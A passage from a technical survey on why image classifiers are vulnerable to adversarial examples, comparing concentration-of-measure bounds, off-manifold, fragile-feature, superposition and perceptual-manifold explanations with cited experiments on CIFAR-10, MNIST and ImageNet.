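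Their explanation also assumes that training for long enough produces a boundary with a wide margin, and that a wide margin makes a classifier robust. Tanay and Griffin give a counterexample to the second assumption. They made two classes of images that a linear classifier could separate without any adversarial examples, then replaced 5% of the images with random noise. When a support vector machine was allowed some training errors, its boundary was tilted only about 3 degrees from the least vulnerable one. When it had to separate every training example with the widest possible margin, the tilt was about 87 degrees, and imperceptible perturbations fooled it. It maximised the distance from the boundary to the closest examples by using directions in which all the other examples were also close to the boundary.

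## The view that high dimension makes small attacks unavoidable

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found that accurate networks were vulnerable even when their data varied in almost every direction, which suggests that off-manifold directions are not the only cause of vulnerability. The data lie on two concentric spheres in $n$-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Each sphere has dimension $n-1$, so its codimension is only 1.

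The argument that small attacks are unavoidable in high dimension relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible volume. The points that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, so even a classifier that makes few errors has a misclassified point near almost every input, whatever its architecture and training.

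### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate has an average square of $1/n$. When $n$ is large, a single coordinate approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 500$ the standard deviation is 0.045, so nearly all points have a first coordinate between −0.14 and 0.14. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction is treated as the pole.

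Now suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the sphere, and all its errors lie in a cap around the pole. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.1%, so the cap begins where the first coordinate reaches $3.09/\sqrt{n}$. A random point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is about $3.09/\sqrt{n}$ from the cap on average. For $n = 500$ that distance is 0.14, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

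A cap is the best case for the defender. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a set of a given size can grow when one adds a margin around it, shows that no other error set of the same size is further from a random point on average. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error therefore satisfies, approximately,

$$d \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

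where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate increases this distance very slowly. To double it from 0.14 to 0.28 at $n=500$, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in a thousand to about three in ten billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then attacked the network with a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its true label cannot change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For an error rate of one in ten million, the upper bound on this average distance is 0.23.

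They also trained 60 networks with three architectures and five sizes of training set. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound. These networks' errors were about as far from typical points as they could be, so only a lower error rate would have made the networks more robust.

The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One of the architectures can represent the correct boundary exactly, and with unlimited training data it learned to classify every point correctly. With a million training examples, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but it still had adversarial examples.

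The bound explains much less about real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that covers 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. Digits vary much more in a few directions than in the others, so an error set at the far end of one of these directions can be small and still far from most digits. That is impossible on a high-dimensional sphere, where the data vary equally in every direction.

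### The same argument for other data

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to any data distribution that concentrates in the same way. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the data that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half of the data. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error.

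To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs lay further than $b$ from every error. All but a share $\alpha(b)$ of the inputs would then lie within $b$ of this half. The errors make up more than a share $\alpha(b)$, so at least one error would lie within $b$ of this half, which contradicts the assumption.

For spheres, cubes and Gaussian data in $n$ dimensions, $\alpha(b)$ shrinks so quickly as $n$ grows that the necessary perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the size of a typical input. The theorem also covers inputs with $n$ independent coordinates when the attacker may change a few of them by any amount. If CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates were independent, and a classifier mislabelled 1% of images, an attacker could fool it on at least half of all images by changing at most 128 coordinates. Real pixels are far from independent, so this figure doesn't apply to photographs. The relevant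 dimension is that of the space the data fill, which is the intrinsic dimension if the data lie on a manifold.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image. The generator has to be smooth, in the sense that moving the $d$ numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose label an attacker can change with a perturbation of length $\eta$ is at least

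$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

With $\eta = 2L$ this share is 83%. On the same scale a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is relatively small if $d$ is large and $L$ is not. The relevant dimension is $d$, the intrinsic dimension. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

The perturbed images in this theorem also come from the generator, so they are on the data manifold. Fawzi and colleagues prove that leaving the manifold need not help the attacker much. A defender can modify any classifier to first find the closest image the generator can produce and then label that image. To fool this modified classifier, the attacker needs a perturbation at least half as long as the shortest one that works on the manifold.

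They compared their bound with real networks, using a generator with $d = 100$. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that perturbations of at most 10% of the image's length can change the label of a quarter of images. Perturbations of only about 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound would allow a classifier to be 50 to 500 times more robust than these networks, so it accounts for little of their vulnerability.

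Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator and assume only that no class is too dense anywhere. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of class $c$, relative to an even spread over the cube of all possible images. Consider any classifier that gives the label $c$ to at most half of the cube. A random image of class $c$ is either already mislabelled or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

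$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the exponent in the published theorem, and the formula above uses the corrected version.

If the images were uniform noise over the cube, $U_c$ would be 1, and the bound would apply to at least 85% of them at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. But real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube. If a class used only half of the brightness range in each of 3,072 coordinates, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing for budgets below about 26. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even for uniform noise. The theorem is about the ambient space, but its bound depends on how thin the data are through $U_c$, which is infinite for data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional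 surface.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that a larger ambient dimension does not by itself make robustness harder. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies both the digit's ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier by $b$. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in training.

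They also found CIFAR-10 images much easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although both have about 3,100 coordinates. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They call the question of whether small attacks are unavoidable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

The bounds of Fawzi and Shafahi apply even to a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier changes its answer only where the true class changes, so the bounds imply that images of different classes lie close together. People would then confuse these images too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input.

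### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

A classifier can have errors near almost every input and still look stable, because random noise seldom reaches them. A random perturbation of length $r$ is spread across $n$ directions, so it moves a point only about $r/\sqrt{n}$ along any one of them. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so noise typically has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to move a point equally far in that perturbation's direction.

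Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a limit on how often noise succeeds. If a flat decision boundary lies at a distance $\epsilon$ from a point, noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 coordinates and noise up to ten times as long as $\epsilon$, this is about one in ten million.

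They also describe a simple model in which a classifier is accurate, vulnerable and apparently stable at once. Each class is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. In three dimensions the classes would be almost impossible to tell apart. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point is on the correct side of the plane and about 0.05 from it. The classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million, yet all but about two in a million have an adversarial example within 0.1.

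Sutton and colleagues then trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and found adversarial perturbations for about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. At least one changed the label for 0.17% of the images when the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, 2.6% when they were up to five times as long, and 41% when they were up to ten times as long. The last two figures are far higher than the flat-boundary limit allows, so either the boundaries curve or the attack missed some shorter adversarial perturbations.

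On ImageNet's much larger images, attacks succeeded 94% of the time against one standard network. Random noise up to ten times as large as the attacks changed the label of only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. Training CIFAR-10 networks with random noise barely reduced their vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, examine data that occupy a very small volume. They prove that a classifier can be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length $\epsilon$ only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set of volume at most $C e^{-n\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. They call this property concentration, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

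The proof relies on how quickly volume grows in high dimensions. If a classifier is robust on a class, it must give that class's label to every point within $\epsilon$ of the protected data. This enlarged region has a far greater volume than the protected data alone, and it must fit inside the input space, so the protected data must occupy a tiny volume.

Two localised classes could occupy the same small set, so localisation alone does not make a robust classifier possible. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its data, and that at most a share $\gamma$ of its data lies within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most $\delta + \gamma$ of inputs under attack. Roughly, this classifier gives a class's label to everything within $\epsilon$ of that class's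 set.

One of their examples uses a high-dimensional sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, with a density that becomes infinite at $P$, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not show that the first class is vulnerable, because that class's density has no upper limit. A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes robustly. Concentration of measure helps the defender, because nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator when $P$ is taken as the pole. A boundary can therefore lie far from the first class and from nearly all of the second.

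The earlier theorems are still correct, but they don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. That depends on whether image classes are small enough and far enough apart. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably localised, because people classify them robustly. Measurements also suggest that something other than concentration limits current networks. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how strongly MNIST and CIFAR-10 data concentrate, and found that in most settings the best robust networks failed under attack far more often than concentration alone would require.

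*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, a restricted class of learning algorithms may be unable to find it efficiently. It concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What happens as images get larger

MNIST and ImageNet images differ in content as well as in number of pixels, so comparing the two datasets cannot separate the effects of each. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by shrinking the same high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated images that the classifier has to trace to one of ten generators (ResynthDB).

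For each dataset and size they trained four architectures in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with a denoising network. This gave 192 networks. They used PGD to look for the smallest perturbation that worked on each image against each network. They measured perturbations by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per coordinate on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

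The table shows the MSE that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The ℓ2 lengths are converted from these figures.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | Fall in MSE | ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
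| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. This is true if the perturbation is measured by its mean squared change per pixel (MSE). Its total ℓ2 length grew in all three datasets, because the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates. If the necessary ℓ2 length had stayed constant, the MSE would have fallen by a factor of 39. If it had grown in proportion to the image's width, as it does for the best possible classifier on enlarged MNIST digits, the MSE would not have fallen at all. The results are between these two cases.

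They also found that forcing a network to give a particular wrong label took, on average, an MSE about two to four times as large as causing any error. This ratio mostly fell as image size increased.

The fall in MSE can't be an unavoidable effect of dimension. A defender could shrink a 256 × 256 image to 64 × 64 by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels, and then apply a network trained on small images. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so the attacker would need at least as large an MSE as if they attacked the small-image network directly. On VegSeed, fooling the most robust network at 256 × 256 took an MSE nine times smaller than at 64 × 64. Networks trained on larger images apparently learn to rely on fine detail that is easier to disturb, although this detail may also make them more accurate.

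Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether image classes are localised. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most and least, and calculated its volume for image sizes from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96. The calculation needs more images than coordinates, so they added altered copies of the images. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's sides shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05 as the images grew. With classes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing until the MSE reaches at least 0.25, equivalent to changing every pixel by half the brightness range.

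However, the box around the whole dataset also shrank, so the small volume is mostly a property of the images as a whole, not of individual classes. The study did not measure whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a measurement that is generally intractable for real images. It leaves open how much of the vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

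### What the bounds imply for randomised defences

A bound that holds for every classifier also holds for the average of many networks, because that average is itself a classifier. Sampling one network for each query cannot remove the limit either. Choosing the label that the random networks give most often at each input defines a deterministic classifier. If this classifier meets a theorem's conditions, most inputs have a small perturbation that makes it wrong. At such a perturbed input, some wrong label is at least as likely as the right one, so a randomly chosen network is wrong at least half the time. Sampling can therefore reduce the attack success rate that the theorem guarantees by at most half.

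Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers which agree on most data share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on at most 5% of images and no class is too large, at least 89% of images have a perturbation of length $3L$ that changes both classifiers' answers. This may explain transfer, which the dimpled manifold model leaves open. It also limits the benefit of averaging over networks that agree on the data and differ elsewhere, because the shared perturbations lead to other points on the data manifold.

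But the theorem covers only perturbations of roughly the length at which every classifier becomes vulnerable. The perturbations that fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are hundreds of times shorter, and these theorems do not rule out removing them by averaging.

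## The view that the cause lies in what networks learn

### Attacks that stay on the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built attacks that had to stay on the data manifold and found that they still succeed, so attacks do not work only by leaving it. They used handwritten characters (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), celebrity faces (CelebA) and a synthetic collection, FONTS, which consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program draws each FONTS image from a short list of settings, so they knew the manifold of this collection exactly.

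Their attacker changes the settings instead of the pixels. If a decoder turns the settings $z$ into an image, the attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ that raises the loss of the classifier $f$:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

For the other three collections, they trained a separate generative model on each class and used it as the decoder. A model trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, so the attack should not change the true label. By their definition, an on-manifold adversarial example must still be more likely to belong to its original class than to any other.

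The successful attacks look like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the image more.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, since the data distribution could have produced any of these images and the attack only finds the mislabelled ones faster than random testing would. Training on such images also made the networks more accurate, by a large amount on FONTS but hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models approximated the manifold less well.

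By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed as the training set grew and the test error fell. The perturbation budget was large (0.3 in ℓ∞), so these attacks might have succeeded regardless of the training set, but the average perturbation needed on CelebA also barely changed. More data made the networks better on the manifold without making them more robust off it, as the off-manifold view predicts.

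They also projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the FONTS manifold and almost always recovered the original image, so the attacks had moved the images off the manifold nearly at right angles to it. This is weaker evidence, because a random perturbation would also be nearly at right angles to a manifold with about six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

### Predictive but fragile features

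Networks might also respond to faint changes because faint patterns really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

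$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any useful feature, including fragile ones that an attacker can reverse without changing anything a person would notice. Separately trained networks learn similar features from similar data, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

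In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version, every class moved to the next one in a fixed order, so the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained on that version still labelled 43.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to the original results cited in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

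A second experiment tried to remove the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the original training images. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a network some robustness, but not much at the usual perturbation budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to fragile features that remain in the altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, because if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them.

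Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples, which he calls bugs, don't involve features that generalise. He attacked one network while requiring a group of ten others to keep giving the correct label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against its target but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. A network trained on the non-transferring examples with their new labels got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, so the perturbations contained almost nothing that generalises.

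He also built a task with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A network trained until it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image when the perturbations were 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability came from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed every adversarial example to useful features, and that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that depend on them.

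How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how far an adversarial perturbation shifted the copies' average prediction. They divided this by the typical shift between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 indicates a bug. At small budgets, many successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs. Above a certain budget, most used features that the networks share.

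Bugs are easily undone by random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training. At 16/255, 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to their original label after these changes, while about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours fit the data equally well, protects specifically against bugs.

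### Features that share dimensions

The fragile-features account says little about how a network comes to respond so strongly to a faint pattern. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's activity $h$ gives

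$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any natural image, and networks can learn thresholds that suppress it. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose interference pushes feature $j$ in the same direction. The perturbation looks like noise because these features have nothing in common except their overlap with feature $j$.

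Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The rarer each feature is, the more features the network represents, so they could control superposition by changing how often features occur. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

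The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. At a fixed number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but it could also mean that the activity in robust networks varies along fewer directions. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be one cause among several.

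In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a toy network that compresses evidence about $k$ classes into fewer than $k$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, and scores class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. They showed mathematically that the best ℓ2 perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$ is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the network had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

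This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the training data were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlap between class vectors predicted well which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions in the layer before the output, so overlap between class vectors probably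 explains little of their vulnerability. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make the effective dimension much smaller, and the correlation rose to 0.79 when it did. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but the evidence is preliminary.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect the resulting attacks to leave the data manifold, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. Their explanation is therefore compatible with the off-manifold view, and would explain why attacks in particular off-manifold directions work on many networks.

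### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues consider everything that a network accepts as a cat, whether or not it resembles one. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of inputs that the network assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises $\ln p(c \mid x)$ until the confidence passes the threshold. They clip every pixel to the permitted range as they go. Repeating this a million times gives enough samples to estimate a dimension by the two methods they used for photographs, which are the participation ratio and the comparison of nearest-neighbour distances.

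The same procedure was applied to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The set contains every image whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6, although real photographs typically score about 0.3. The nearest-neighbour figures for perceptual manifolds are all lower bounds.

| Network | Input coordinates | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Same estimates for photographs |
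|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 and 24 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 and 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated | about 20 (participation ratio) |

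A string of random letters used as a caption gave CLIP a perceptual manifold of about the same dimension as a meaningful caption did.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these sets cause adversarial examples. If the cat set extends in nearly every direction, any image of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

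$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The coordinates of two random points differ by 1/6 on average when squared. Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore contributes 1/6. Within the ellipsoid's own $d$ directions, the point is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance in their simulation fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

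If the argument is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The average squared distance from a noise image was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

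The samples mostly look like noise, even for a network with 43% robust accuracy. For a network with 71%, samples from the classes of lowest dimension were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. But even in the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples vary most overlap hardly more than by chance with the directions in which photographs vary most.

### What the measurements of dimension establish

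The figure of 3,060 reflects the starting noise more than the network. For $N$ samples of pure uniform noise in $D$ dimensions, the participation ratio is about $D/(1+D/N)$. With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured. For ImageNet it gives about 131,000, and they report over 130,000. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make an ordinary network confidently label it a cat, so the samples retain the dimension of the noise. If the same procedure started from images of a single flat colour, which have three degrees of freedom, and added no randomness of its own, the set of samples would have at most three dimensions.

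Strictly, the dimension of a perceptual manifold is always $D$, because the network's confidence changes continuously and stays above the threshold after a small enough change to any pixel. People also still recognise a cat when a little noise is added to any of the 3,072 coordinates. Comparing 3,060 with 10 or 20 therefore sets everything a network accepts against a collection of clean photographs, when it should be compared with everything a person accepts.

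The two successful predictions are also less independent than they seem. If the search crosses the threshold after a short step, the samples stay close to the noise, which produces both a short distance and a high participation ratio. The networks also differ in confidence. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network but routine ones for an ordinary network, and this alone could make the robust network's set harder to reach.

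A smaller problem is that the distances were measured from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for the truck class, starting from photographs of other classes, and found distances that were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise.

The ellipsoid model doesn't show that high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. If the radii were negligible, the formula would give a squared distance of $D/6$, or 512, for any $d$. The distance falls only because each added dimension has a large radius. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the largest Euclidean length the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

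The study is also correlational. Nobody trained a network to have a lower-dimensional perceptual manifold and then tested its robustness. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms, or the lower dimension could result from the robustness.

An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. Fort and colleagues cut the input space with random flat slices and looked for the smallest slice in which optimisation could find a confident example of a class. If that slice has dimension $d^*$, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$. Their CIFAR-10 regions also had more than 3,000 dimensions, but higher dimension went with better accuracy and greater robustness to random noise and other image corruptions. The two studies don't directly contradict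 each other, because they used different measures and Fort and colleagues did not compare dimension with robustness to attacks. They do show that high dimension is not a weakness in every sense.

There is still good evidence that a small change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network confident that the image belongs to any given class, and that this doesn't work on a robust network. But this is nearly the same as saying that ordinary networks are vulnerable, except that the starting images are noise instead of photographs.

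### Comparing the predictions

The table compares this view's predictions with those of the two geometric views. Its last column mainly follows the fragile-features account, because the superposition and perceptual-manifold accounts make fewer definite predictions about these cases.

| | Directions off the manifold | High dimension | What networks learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks confined to the manifold | Need much larger perturbations | Find errors close to most inputs unless the error rate is extremely low | Succeed where they can change a predictive pattern |
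| Removing dimensions from images | Should restore robustness | Helps only if it lowers the intrinsic dimension | Helps by discarding fragile features, at a cost in accuracy |
| More accurate networks | No more robust off the manifold | Slightly more robust | No more robust if the accuracy comes from fragile features |
| Averaging over networks | Helps if they differ off the manifold | Cannot exceed the theoretical limit | Removes only the weaknesses they don't share |

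The results on attacks confined to the data manifold favour the off-manifold view. Shamir and colleagues needed much longer perturbations for these attacks, and Stutz and colleagues also found them harder. However, the high-dimensional argument predicts the close link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks, and this link also matches the results on concentric spheres.

Removing dimensions has worked less well than the off-manifold view implies. Li and colleagues gained some robustness by training on fewer principal components but lost accuracy, a trade-off that fits the fragile-features account. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports that aligning a network's gradients with a few principal directions of the data, without changing the images, improved its robustness to gradient-based attacks. This supports a causal role for off-manifold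 gradients, although success against gradient-based attacks alone doesn't rule out gradient masking.

Of the three views, the high-dimensional view is the worst at explaining how accuracy relates to ordinary attacks on images. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, more training data reduced the test error without making these attacks less successful, a result that both of the other views allow for. The fragile-features account also explains why the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers are not the robust ones, since adversarial training stops a network from using some of the patterns that make it accurate.

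Averaging networks should remove bugs, which differ from network to network, and keep shared features. Fort and colleagues found that averaging independently trained networks shrinks the regions of high confidence, and that for small groups the codimension of these regions grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks. They did not attack the averages. About half of the PGD examples that Nakkiran made for one network at the usual budget produced the same wrong label in another, which suggests that the benefit of averaging is limited. The attacker in that test knew nothing about the second network. An attacker who targets the average can ignore the bugs and search directly for perturbations that fool most of the networks.

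## The case for averaging over many networks

### Random slopes that cancel

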